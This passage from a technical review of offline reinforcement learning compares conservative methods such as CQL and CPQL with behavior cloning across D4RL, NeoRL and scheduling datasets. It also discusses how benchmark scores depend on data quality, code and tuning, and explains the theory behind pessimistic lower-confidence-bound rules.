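Cloning is hard to beat when nearly every logged run succeeds, but most logs are less uniform. D4RL allows a comparison across data quality because it has five datasets for each of its running robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d): random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert and expert. According to Zhang and colleagues, the random and expert sets hold a million steps each, and training of the medium policy stopped at about a third of the expert's performance. The medium-replay set contains the data collected while training that policy, and the medium-expert set contains equal numbers of steps from the medium and expert policies.

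### Scores by dataset type

Kim and Oh give scores for nine methods on all 15 datasets. The table averages the scores across the three robots for six of these methods. MCQ, from Lyu and colleagues, gives unsupported actions about the same value as the best supported action. CPQL is Kim and Oh's successor to CQL, and its critic learns from several logged steps at a time.

| Data | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | MCQ | CPQL |
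|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 56.1 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 57.8 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Medium-expert | 62.7 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 104.3 | 106.5 |
| Expert | 102.1 | 104.9 | 104.8 | 100.4 | 104.9 | 108.0 |

CPQL has the highest average in every row, so its score is a lower bound on the best score achievable with the data. CQL scores 28 points lower than CPQL on medium data, 20 on random, 15 on medium-replay, 10 on medium-expert and 8 on expert. The relative loss is largest on random data, where CQL's score is only a third of CPQL's.

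On medium data, CQL beats cloning by less than 2 points, while CPQL beats it by 29. The data evidently contained enough information to learn a much better policy, but CQL stayed close to the mediocre one that generated them. On expert data, even CPQL beats cloning by only 6 points, so a method that stays close to the data loses little performance.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores come from several research groups. Kim and Oh ran CPQL themselves, copied the TD3+BC and MCQ scores from the papers that introduced those methods, and took the cloning and CQL scores from reruns by Lyu and colleagues. The IQL scores come partly from the original IQL paper and partly from those reruns. CQL's scores also varied a lot between runs. On expert Hopper data they averaged 96.5 with a standard deviation of 28 over four runs, and this dataset accounts for two thirds of CQL's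 shortfall on expert data.

The newer methods also benefit from more tuning. Kim and Oh chose CPQL's two settings separately for each dataset from a grid of 56 combinations, and Lyu and colleagues tuned MCQ's main coefficient for each task. TD3+BC used the same α throughout.

The ordering also holds with shorter training. Kim and Oh report results for CQL and CPQL after about 300,000 updates as well as after a million. At 300,000, CQL's shortfall was 19 points on medium data, 12 on random, 9 on medium-replay and 3 on medium-expert.

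### Weaker penalties suit poorer data

The best settings for CPQL may explain why CQL loses most on poor data. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the best penalty weight α was 0.1 for random and medium data, 0.1 to 0.5 for medium-replay, and 3 to 10 for medium-expert and expert data. Walker2d varied less, with 0.5 on random data and 1 on everything else. Kim and Oh tried no value below 0.1, so an even weaker penalty might have done better on the poorest data. They describe 5 and 10 as the typical choices for CQL. If the best values for CQL are similar to those for CPQL, these choices are about right for expert data on HalfCheetah and Hopper but 50 to 100 times too high for random and medium data.

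The comparison is more direct on three of the 15 datasets, where CPQL did best with its multi-step setting at zero. At that setting, its critic learns from one step at a time, as CQL's does, so CPQL is essentially CQL with a different α.

| Data | CPQL's α | CPQL, one-step | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 0.1 | 31.5 | 7.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.1 | 66.6 | 47.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |

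On the two poorer datasets, much of CQL's shortfall appears to come from too large an α. The comparison is imperfect because the CQL scores come from different code, which can change results a lot. On one of the large ant mazes, one-step CPQL with an α of 5 scored 46.6, while the published score for CQL is 14.9.

Removing the penalty still lowers scores on most datasets, as SAC's failures in Kumar and colleagues' comparison showed. When Lyu and colleagues reran SAC on the same 15 datasets, the main exceptions were on HalfCheetah. SAC scored 29.7 on the random HalfCheetah data, 12 points more than CQL. On the medium HalfCheetah data it averaged 55.2, also above CQL, but with a standard deviation of 27.8. A HalfCheetah run doesn't end early when the robot makes a mistake, which may be why learning without the penalty worked better there.

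D4RL users can't vary the behavior policy, so Kim and Oh also made their own Walker2d data. They stopped training a policy when its normalized score reached 20 and recorded 200,000 steps from it. With α at 5, CQL learned a policy that scored 45.9, more than double the behavior policy's score, and CPQL reached 81.3. CQL's critic assigned an average value of 76, which was far too low even for this weak behavior policy, whose own average value was about 193. CPQL's average was 174.

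### Measuring quality and diversity

The five D4RL types differ in both quality and range of behavior, with expert data being better but narrower than random data. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) proposes a separate measure for each property. *Trajectory quality* is the average return of the logged runs, rescaled like a normalized score but with the expert at 1 instead of 100.

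*State-action coverage* is the number of distinct state-action pairs, relative to a reference dataset of the same size from the same task:

SACo = distinct pairs in the dataset / distinct pairs in the reference

A dataset's coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs it contains divided by the number in a reference dataset. The reference is the complete record of an online learner's training, which is assumed to be the most varied data available. If a dataset contains 30,000 distinct pairs and the reference contains 60,000, the dataset's coverage is 0.5.

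Coverage in this sense ignores frequency. If a log has 1,000 visits to a state with two possible actions, coverage is the same whether the actions are split 500 to 500 or 999 to 1, but CQL's penalty on the rarer action is far higher in the second case. Coverage also counts useful and useless state-action pairs alike, whereas the concentrability coefficient C\* depends only on the pairs an optimal policy would visit.

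Schweighofer and colleagues built 150 datasets from six small games and control tasks. The data came from random play, expert play, an expert that acts at random 20% of the time, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, and the complete training record. They trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

Cloning did well only when quality was high. DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with no protection against unfamiliar actions, needed high coverage, as did two of its variants. The three conservative methods (BCQ, CQL and CRR) did well when either quality or coverage was high, or when both were moderate. Their advantage over the DQN family was largest on data with high quality and low coverage, where familiar actions are good and unfamiliar ones are very risky.

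These tasks have only two to four actions. Each score comes from the best policy at any point in training, which Schweighofer and colleagues identified by running the policies. Using the best policy hides collapses late in training, so the scores probably overstate how well the unprotected methods perform.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports an experiment that varies coverage directly. DQN learned unreliably from high-reward data with little variety, but improved substantially when the dataset was made to cover more state-action pairs. CQL already learned well from the high-reward data without the extra coverage and gained little from it.

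### Why replay data favor reinforcement learning

Methods compare very differently on medium data, which is collected by a partly trained policy, and medium-replay data, which is logged while training that policy. Cloning scores 56.1 on medium data and 24.8 on medium-replay, because it copies the early failures along with the later successes. CQL improves from 57.8 to 72.0, even though the average run in the medium-replay data is worse.

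Replay data help CQL because they show several actions in similar states and the rewards that followed, so the critic can compare actions using evidence instead of extrapolating, as it would with medium data. The variety also makes CQL's frequency-based penalty less harmful, because a better action is less likely to be rare in a log from many policies. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute most algorithms' high scores on replay data to the data's good balance of quality and coverage.

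Most of the improvement comes from the Hopper robot, where CQL's score rises by 36 points. The score rises by 9 points on Walker2d and drops slightly on HalfCheetah.

Medium-expert data also favor reinforcement learning over plain cloning, but for a simpler reason. Half of the steps are expert, so a learner only has to tell the two halves apart. Cloning only the better runs would work about as well, without any stitching.

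Random data vary widely in actions but little in states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy covers the actions well only in the states it can reach. A random Hopper policy falls after about 22 steps, so its log contains almost no running. This probably explains why even CPQL averages only 30.5 on random data, and it means that conservatism does not cause most of the gap to 100.

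Mixing good and bad data adds variety, but it doesn't necessarily let an algorithm compare different actions in the same states. Zhang and colleagues combined 900,000 random steps with 100,000 expert steps and had a clustering algorithm split the unlabeled mixture in two. The smaller cluster held about 95% of the expert steps, along with no random steps for HalfCheetah and only 110 for Walker2d. The algorithm grouped steps by state, action and reward together, so the states alone may overlap more than this suggests.

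The shrinking expert share explains only part of CQL's decline on such mixtures. Zhang and colleagues' version of CQL gives rare clusters more weight and uses a milder lower bound. Its score fell much more slowly on the same HalfCheetah and Walker2d mixtures, though the two methods were close on Hopper. Kim and Oh tested CPQL on a richer Walker2d mixture, with half the steps from a policy scoring 20, 30% from one scoring 60 and 20% from one scoring 100. CPQL scored 98.6, although the average policy score, weighted by share of steps, was 48.

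### Human data for a simulated hand

The pattern from the running robots doesn't clearly hold for Adroit, D4RL's simulated hand. Its "human" datasets are small sets of demonstrations by people, and its "cloned" datasets mix demonstrations with runs of a policy that imitates them. In Kim and Oh's figures, CQL scores a total of 93.6 over the eight datasets and cloning scores 93.9.

Most of that total comes from a single task, twirling a pen. On the human pen data, cloning scored 34.4 and CQL 37.5, while IQL scored 71.5 and CPQL 72.1. The highest score was 106.2, from CSVE, which applies CQL's idea to the values of states. CQL therefore lost a great deal here, and skilled demonstrators evidently don't guarantee a small loss when the demonstrations are few. Kim and Oh used a discount factor of 0.9 for CPQL on this task and 0.99 elsewhere, so CPQL's lead over CQL may not come from milder conservatism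 alone.

On the other three tasks (hammering a nail, opening a door and moving a ball), no method scored above 15 on either type of data. The loss from conservatism can't be estimated on these tasks, because no competing method did well enough to indicate what score the data could support.

The type of data also affects scores on other benchmarks, though not always in the same direction. Schweighofer and colleagues cite Gulcehre and colleagues (2021), who used RL Unplugged, a collection of datasets from various policies, and found that their methods scored differently with data from a noisy expert than with data from an expert.

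### Learning to schedule from random solutions

Random data are the weakest source on the running robots but can be excellent elsewhere. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) studies job-shop scheduling, in which a factory processes many jobs on shared machines. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and the scheduler decides which operation goes to which machine next, aiming to finish the last operation as early as possible. The paper's method, CDQAC, adds CQL's penalty to a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average.

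Training data for 500 scheduling problems was generated in four ways. The first dataset came from simple dispatching rules, such as giving priority to the job with the most operations left. The second came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining them. The third combined the first two, and the fourth contained schedules built from random choices. The table shows how much longer the resulting schedules took than the best known ones, in percent, so lower is better.

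| | Dispatching rules | Genetic algorithm | Both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 29.1 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| IQL | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| CDQAC | 12.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Best scheduler behind the data | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28.2 |
| *Coverage (dispatching rules = 1)* | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| *Trajectory quality* | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

CDQAC learned its best policy from random schedules, with 10.7% excess time compared with 28.2% for the schedules themselves. Random data had only a small lead over the other datasets, however. Results for the genetic-algorithm data varied by about 2 points between runs, and random data and the combined dataset tied at 5.9% when CDQAC built 100 schedules per problem and kept the best. When CDQAC built only one schedule, its excess time was 13.1%, compared with 6.7% for the genetic algorithm. Keeping the best of 100 reduced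 CDQAC's excess time to 6.4%.

Across these datasets and some variants of the dispatching-rule data, van Remmerden and colleagues found that CDQAC's excess time fell as coverage rose (rank correlation −0.95) and was almost unrelated to trajectory quality (0.16). Their coverage figures don't adjust for the amount of data, though. The random dataset has 100 schedules per problem and the dispatching-rule dataset only 16, which accounts for most of the difference in coverage between those two. The amount of data doesn't explain every difference in coverage, because the genetic algorithm's dataset has 200 schedules per problem but less than half as many distinct pairs as the random dataset.

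They attribute the success of random data to two features of scheduling. Every step has an informative reward, which is how much the decision lengthens the schedule, and these rewards add up exactly to the objective. Every schedule also has the same number of steps, so a random scheduler reaches the end just as a good one does. A random Hopper policy, by contrast, falls before it reaches the states that matter.

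To test this explanation, they removed each feature in turn, training on small problems.

| Change to the data | Dispatching rules | Genetic algorithm | Both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| 10% chance of ending at each step | 27.4 | 38.0 | 33.8 | 39.1 |
| Every negative reward set to −1 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 20.5 |
| Reward only at the end | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.7 |

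Random data fell from first place to last, or tied for last, in all three cases. Shortening the schedules hurt results the most, which is consistent with the comparison with Hopper, although it hurt them badly on every dataset.

The benefit of random data also depends on the learner. IQL never evaluates unseen actions during training, and it performed worst when trained on random schedules. Behavior cloning performed best when trained on the genetic algorithm's schedules, as expected of a method that only imitates its data.

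*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) found a similar pattern in models of very large populations of interacting agents. Coverage correlated strongly with performance, while trajectory quality was a weaker predictor except when the data were fully random or came from an expert.

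## How far can benchmark scores be trusted to show the cost?

Most estimated losses are differences between normalized scores, and most of those scores come from D4RL. These differences also depend on which return is set to 100, which data release and code produced the scores, and how many policies the researchers ran in the simulator before reporting one. Any of these can change a score by tens of points, which is as large as many of the estimated losses.

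### What an average hides

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, reimplemented ten offline methods and trained each one four times on 30 D4RL datasets. Averaged over all 30, CQL scored 37.6 and behavior cloning 38.0, so the overall average shows no gain from CQL's critic and penalty. The averages for individual groups of tasks, such as Maze2D (a simple maze without a walking robot) and Adroit (a simulated hand), look quite different.

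| Tasks (datasets) | Cloning | CQL | IQL | EDAC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots (9) | 50.4 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| Maze2D (3) | 1.1 | 33.7 | 46.2 | 82.6 | 96.8 |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Adroit (12) | 48.2 | 1.5 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 59.4 |
| All (30) | 38.0 | 37.6 | 61.9 | 43.7 | 76.0 |

CQL beat cloning by about 30 points on the first three groups and lost by 47 on the hand, which has the most datasets. The loss on the hand is weak evidence about conservatism, because CQL scored around zero there even on expert data, where cloning scored above 100. Tarasov and colleagues suspect that the settings did not carry over from one programming framework to another. EDAC did best on the running robots, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that it loses the least performance to conservatism, but it scored zero on every ant maze.

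The averages also mix units, because a score of 100 is defined differently for each group of tasks. According to *Value Memory Graph* (2022), the reference for the ant mazes is an estimate of the highest possible score, while the reference for the hand is a policy that first imitated people and then improved through online training. A ten-point gain is ten more successes in 100 attempts on an ant maze, but about 1,240 more units of return on HalfCheetah.

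The reference expert, whose score is set at 100, is not optimal either. On the large Maze2D dataset, TD3+BC scored 97.1, close to the expert, but AWAC, which clones logged actions with extra weight on those of high estimated value, scored 215.5 on the same data. TD3+BC therefore fell at least 118 points short of what the data allowed.

Some datasets have the opposite problem, and nearly every method scores close to the maximum. On Walker2d medium-expert data, all the methods in the comparison except plain cloning scored between 107 and 115, so a loss would be hard to detect. EDAC scored above 99 on five of the nine robot datasets, and Tarasov and colleagues knew of no algorithm that did much better on these tasks. Including such datasets in an average makes the losses on other datasets look smaller. CQL trails EDAC by an average of 15 points across the running robots, but by 43 on medium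 Hopper data and only 5 on Walker2d medium-expert.

### Which checkpoint, which release, whose code

A policy's return rises and falls during training, so its benchmark score depends on whether researchers report the last policy or the best one they saw. Tarasov and colleagues report both, averaged over the nine robot locomotion datasets.

| Method | Last policy | Best policy during training |
|---|---|---|
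| Cloning | 50.4 | 70.2 |
| TD3+BC | 76.5 | 84.8 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 84.7 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 96.4 |

Cloning gains 20 points from the switch and CQL gains 6, so CQL's lead shrinks from 28 points to 15. The right-hand column applies only to a user who can test the policy throughout training. Comparisons that give only one method its best checkpoint, as Kumar, Hong and colleagues did for cloning, favor that method.

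Scores from different D4RL releases are also hard to compare. In an extreme case, TD3+BC's score on medium Hopper data drops 40 points between two releases. For the ant maze, robot hand and kitchen tasks, *Value Memory Graph* reports that the releases contain the same transitions and that the newer ones correct details such as wrong termination steps. Even these corrections can affect a critic, because the target for a step marked as final leaves out the value of the next state. A misplaced end marker therefore changes the values of the steps leading up to it.

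Papers handle the problem in different ways. *VIPO* (2025) replaces one older method's original scores, which came from the benchmark's first release, with another group's rerun on a later release. It also reruns CQL with third-party code. A column headed "CQL" can therefore contain results from different sources.

For example, CQL's scores on the medium Hopper data differ sharply between papers. Kumar and colleagues originally reported 58.0, An and colleagues 61.9, and Tarasov and colleagues 59.1. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, got 7.6 with their own code. The table compares the last two sources.

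| Data | CQL, 2022 code | CQL, 2025 code |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 45.0 | 55.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 95.6 | 66.1 |
| Hopper medium | 59.1 | 7.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 95.1 | 103.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 99.3 | 12.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 80.8 | 87.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 109.6 | 88.9 |

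A different release of the data probably didn't cause the difference, since the two groups agree to within about 2 points on medium Hopper data for both cloning (53.5 and 55.7) and EDAC (101.7 and 100.8). The 2025 version of CQL scores higher than the earlier one on varied data but much lower on most of the narrow sets. On expert data it scores between 1 and 4 on all three robots, while cloning scores above 90. Unpenalized SAC failed in much the same way on expert data, so the newer code may in effect apply a much weaker penalty. This is an inference from the scores, and Jackson and colleagues describe their results as matching earlier implementations.

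The two versions of CQL lead to opposite diagnoses. EDAC's score is a lower bound on what the data allow. On medium Hopper data, the 2022 code scores 43 points below EDAC and slightly above cloning, as one would expect of an overly conservative method. The 2025 code scores 93 points below EDAC and 48 below cloning, which suggests too little conservatism. Jackson and colleagues leave CQL out of a unified algorithm that they build from the other methods because of its "substandard performance", which may be partly due to their version of it.

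### Hidden tuning

When researchers tune in the simulator and report only the best setting, the published score has a tuning gap near zero. The score therefore understates how much performance a user who cannot tune that way would lose to conservatism.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting return as a function of the *online evaluation budget*, the number of trained policies a user can run before choosing one. They demonstrate this with published results from *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that includes its own Hopper datasets. The table gives the expected return of the best policy among the stated number picked at random from all those trained. PLAS is a conservative method that restricts the policy to actions resembling the logged ones.

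| Method | Settings tried | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 |

For example, the figures in the cloning row correspond to three policies with returns of about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. A user who tries one at random can expect their average, 1,794. A user who tries two at random can expect 2,057, the average of the better return in each of the three possible pairs (1,813, 2,179 and 2,179). A user who tries all three is certain to find the best, which returns 2,179.

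For draws in which the same policy can come up twice, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov use a formula. With N returns sorted from V₁, the lowest, to V_N, the expected best of B draws is

Σ over i of V_i · [ (i / N)^B − ((i − 1) / N)^B ]

where the bracket is the probability that the i-th policy is the best one drawn. For the cloning policies and two draws it gives about 1,969. It needs only the returns from one ordinary search over settings, so reporting the whole curve costs no extra training.

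A paper that reported only the last column would show CQL beating cloning by 30%, but a user who can try at most four policies does slightly better with cloning. A single randomly chosen CQL policy returns 37% less than the best one, and a user who cannot test policies takes that loss. This somewhat overstates the loss, because a practitioner would start from recommended settings rather than choose at random. The CQL policies also differ in settings other than the conservatism coefficient.

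Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran equally large hyperparameter searches for CQL, TD3+BC and behavior cloning on simulated stock trading, energy storage in buildings and an industrial control task. Cloning was again competitive when the budget was small.

With no online budget, the user has to choose a policy using only the logged data. Qin and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for each candidate policy and compares the critics' value estimates at the starting states. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) averages the logged returns, giving more weight to runs the candidate policy would have been likely to produce. Qin and colleagues ranked seven learning methods and three simple baselines on 52 tasks, where a lower average rank is better.

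| Selection of settings | Cloning | CQL | CRR | BCQ | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By running the policies | 5.04 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
| By FQE | 3.33 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 6.10 | 8.13 |
| By WIS | 3.77 | 4.60 | 4.42 | 5.85 | 7.88 |

CQL loses its clear lead when its settings are chosen without the simulator, and cloning then ranks above every other learning method. CQL's policies were the same in all three rows. Qin and colleagues found that both estimators had trouble when the candidates included many very poor policies, which the estimators could rate either high or low.

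Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that a simple rule, picking the policy whose actions are closest to the logged ones, often did reasonably well in their tests. They suggest that the rule may add further conservatism after training. If so, it protects users from bad policies but favors policies that improve little on the data.

Some recent methods avoid the search by keeping their settings fixed. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) uses a constraint weight of 1 on every dataset, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses one level of pessimism throughout. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the constraint during training until the policy's actions are, on average, likely enough under the behavior policy, but the user still has to decide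 what counts as likely enough. If researchers chose a fixed value after seeing D4RL scores, it is fitted to D4RL and may not suit a new problem.

### The Clean Slate protocol

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov assume that running a policy gives its true average return. In practice, a trial may be a single episode, and returns vary between episodes. Jackson and colleagues designed a protocol that counts the episodes run instead of the policies tried. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, and these ranges must stay the same on every dataset.

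1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the method's ranges and train a policy with each.
2. Run each policy for many episodes and store every episode's return.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and treat them as the arms of a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which each pull of an arm pays a random amount and the player looks for the arm that pays best on average.
4. Choose an arm by its average payment so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms with few pulls. Pay out the return of one stored episode of that policy, drawn at random.
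5. After each number of pulls, take the policy that looks best and record its true average return.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 500 times and average the results.

The result is a curve of return against the number of test episodes. The left end shows the return for a user who can run few tests, and the right end approaches the score that most papers publish. The fixed ranges put more flexible methods at a disadvantage. A wide range can suit more datasets, but a random draw from it is more likely to be far from the best value. ReBRAC's range for the cloning weight in the policy's objective runs from 0.0005 to 1, a factor of 2,000, while TD3+BC's α varies only from 1 to 4.

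Jackson and colleagues ran ten existing methods on nine D4RL datasets: three each from the running robots and the pen task, and one each from the kitchen, Maze2D and the ant mazes. No method did well on all nine. On five datasets, ReBRAC was the best method for at least one number of episodes, and IQL was on four, but each fell behind other methods on some of the rest.

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO learn a model of the environment and penalize uncertain or unfamiliar predictions. Outside the running robots, none of them ever ranked above sixth, and none beat cloning at any budget. The papers that introduced them had tested them only on running robots. The settings also came from those papers, so the failure may show that the settings do not transfer, a difficulty that a user with a new problem would also face.

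The selected policy's return did not always improve with more testing. On medium Hopper data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Jackson and colleagues call them *distractor policies*. Suppose a steady policy scores 95 in every episode, while a distractor scores 110 in 60% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 74. After one episode each, the distractor looks better 60% of the time. With three such distractors among the candidates, at least one looks better 94% of the time. Trying more policies once each can therefore lead to a worse choice, until repeated episodes reveal the distractors' low scores. Conservative methods are vulnerable to this problem because their returns vary a lot from one episode to the next, as Fujimoto and Gu found.

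### Data from cautious policies

D4RL's replay and random datasets contain a lot of trial and error, which a company running a real system would rarely allow. To imitate data from such a system in NeoRL, Qin and colleagues trained an agent online and saved policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best return it reached. When collecting data, these policies took their usual action 80% of the time and a slightly randomized one otherwise, except in the industrial control task, where no randomness was added. NeoRL covers running robots, industrial control, stock trading, energy storage and sales promotion, with up to 10,000 runs per dataset.

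Cloning is harder to beat on such data because it has few random actions to copy. Even with settings chosen in the simulator, the six other learning methods failed to beat it in 152 of 312 comparisons. Only CQL did significantly better than cloning across all 52 tasks. Qin and colleagues also compared every method with the *working policy*, the existing controller without the added randomness, because a company would replace its controller only with something better. Again, only CQL did significantly better.

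CQL improved less on NeoRL than on D4RL, however. On medium data, it beat the behavior policy by 22.5 points on NeoRL's Hopper and 54.6 on D4RL's, and by 14.3 points on NeoRL's Walker2d and 63.7 on D4RL's. Across four methods and three robots, the gain was larger on D4RL in 10 of 12 cases. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, because NeoRL's medium policies already reach about half of the expert's return, compared with about a third for D4RL's, and so have less room to improve. Qin and colleagues also took the D4RL scores from earlier papers. They argue that pessimism keeps a policy close to the one already in use and that its strength must be chosen carefully. But they did not vary pessimism separately, so the smaller gains may instead come from narrow data that contains less to learn from.

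The seven simulated tasks in *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) add delayed effects of actions, outside influences that the policy can't control, and safety limits that apply to a whole run. The paper reports that current methods often struggle to outperform the policy that collected the data.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench*, the source of the Cube Double task, to test how well methods learn to reach any given state from data without rewards. It has 85 datasets, and scores are success rates over five preset goals, so 100 is the maximum. For each type of task, the team aimed to include at least one that the best method then available solved in 20% to 30% of attempts. Such a task can be solved from the data but leaves room for methods to differ. The longest tasks need about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 in D4RL's ant mazes.

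For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, researchers use task versions with one fixed goal and a matching reward. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), the standard set has 50 tasks in ten environments, half of them about movement and half about handling objects. A low score on these tasks does not by itself show over-conservatism, because long horizons and rare rewards are hard for any critic.

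### Claims that hold on more than one benchmark

Return is sensitive to the coefficient on D4RL, on NeoRL's Hopper and on OGBench, where CQL's success on Cube Double peaked at a middle value of α. Cloning does well when testing is scarce, both on the running robots and in trading, energy and industrial control. For both effects, the direction is more reliable than the size.

Results outside D4RL also give some support to the finding that CQL loses a lot of return on weak data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lists scores for NeoRL's HalfCheetah data from the weakest policy. CQL scores 38.2, compared with 58.5 for VIPO, which penalizes inconsistent value estimates, and 53.1 for the paper's own method, which has no explicit conservatism. The 20-point gap between CQL and the best method is about as large as on D4RL's medium HalfCheetah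 data. The two better methods also learn a model of the robot, so a milder penalty may not be the whole reason they score higher.

Rankings of conservative methods are much less stable across benchmarks. In Tarasov and colleagues' runs on D4RL's medium HalfCheetah data, EDAC scored 21 points higher than CQL. On NeoRL's low-quality data for the same robot, EDAC scored 31.3, which was 7 points lower than CQL.

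## How much return does theory say must be given up?

Benchmark scores depend on the dataset, code and tuning. Theorists study how much return any algorithm must lose because its data are limited, and how much of a conservative method's loss a better algorithm could avoid. Many of their results start from a bandit with a fixed log, a one-step task in which the learner must choose an action using only past rewards.

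### The lower-confidence-bound rule

An average of a few rewards is less reliable than an average of many. The *lower-confidence-bound* (LCB) rule subtracts an allowance for this uncertainty from each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest result. The usual allowance is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log.

Suppose the log contains action A 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and action B 25 times, with an average of 0.75. With an allowance of exactly 1/√n, the rule compares

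- A: 0.60 − 1/√10,000 = 0.59
- B: 0.75 − 1/√25 = 0.55

and picks A. If B's true mean is 0.75, this choice loses 0.15. If B's average stayed at 0.75, the rule would switch to B once the log contained it 40 times.

A *greedy* rule, which picks the highest average without any allowance, chooses B. If B's true mean is only 0.45, the greedy rule loses 0.15 and the LCB rule loses nothing. Such errors are not very rare. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 rewards has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is at least 0.30 too high about 7% of the time.

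The greedy rule does worse when there are more actions whose value it could overestimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, describe a bandit with 1,000 actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The first action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and appears 10,000 times in the log. Every other action pays 1 with probability 0.01 and appears once. At least one of these poor actions almost certainly paid 1 on its only trial, so its average is 1, higher than the good action's average of about 0.99. The greedy rule therefore almost always picks a poor action, while the LCB rule picks the good one.

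Buckman and colleagues argue that longer tasks resemble this bandit, because choosing a policy is like choosing among a huge number of actions. A task with ten states and two actions in each has 1,024 deterministic policies, and the logged data may come from only a few similar ones.

### The pessimistic guarantee

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof of what the LCB rule guarantees. Let R(a) be an action's true mean reward and L(a) its lower bound, and suppose that no true mean lies below its lower bound. Let a\* be the best action and â the one the rule picks. Then R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a\*), so

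R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ R(a\*) − L(a\*).

The conservative rule's loss is at most the distance between the best action's true mean and its lower bound. If B is the best action and its true mean is 0.75, that distance is 0.20, and the actual loss is 0.15. The greedy rule's guarantee depends on the largest estimation error among all the actions.

The proof also works with any other action in place of the best one. If A's true mean is within 0.01 of its average, the LCB rule's choice is at most 0.02 worse than A, whatever B's true mean is.

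Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the guarantee to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step. At each step h it estimates the value of every state-action pair, subtracts a penalty Γ and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for every pair at once, with high probability. If it is, the gap to the optimum satisfies

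J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ over h of E[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

where π̂ is the learned policy and the average is over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would visit. Poor data elsewhere do not raise the bound. The learned policy also doesn't have to stay close to the behavior policy, so it can be much better than the policy that produced the data.

Suppose a task has 10 steps and Γ is 1/√n. The optimal policy's action appears in the dataset 10,000 times at nine of the steps and 25 times at the other. The bound is 2 × (9 × 0.01 + 0.2) = 0.58, and the rare action accounts for 0.40 of it. If that action also appeared 10,000 times, the bound would be 0.20.

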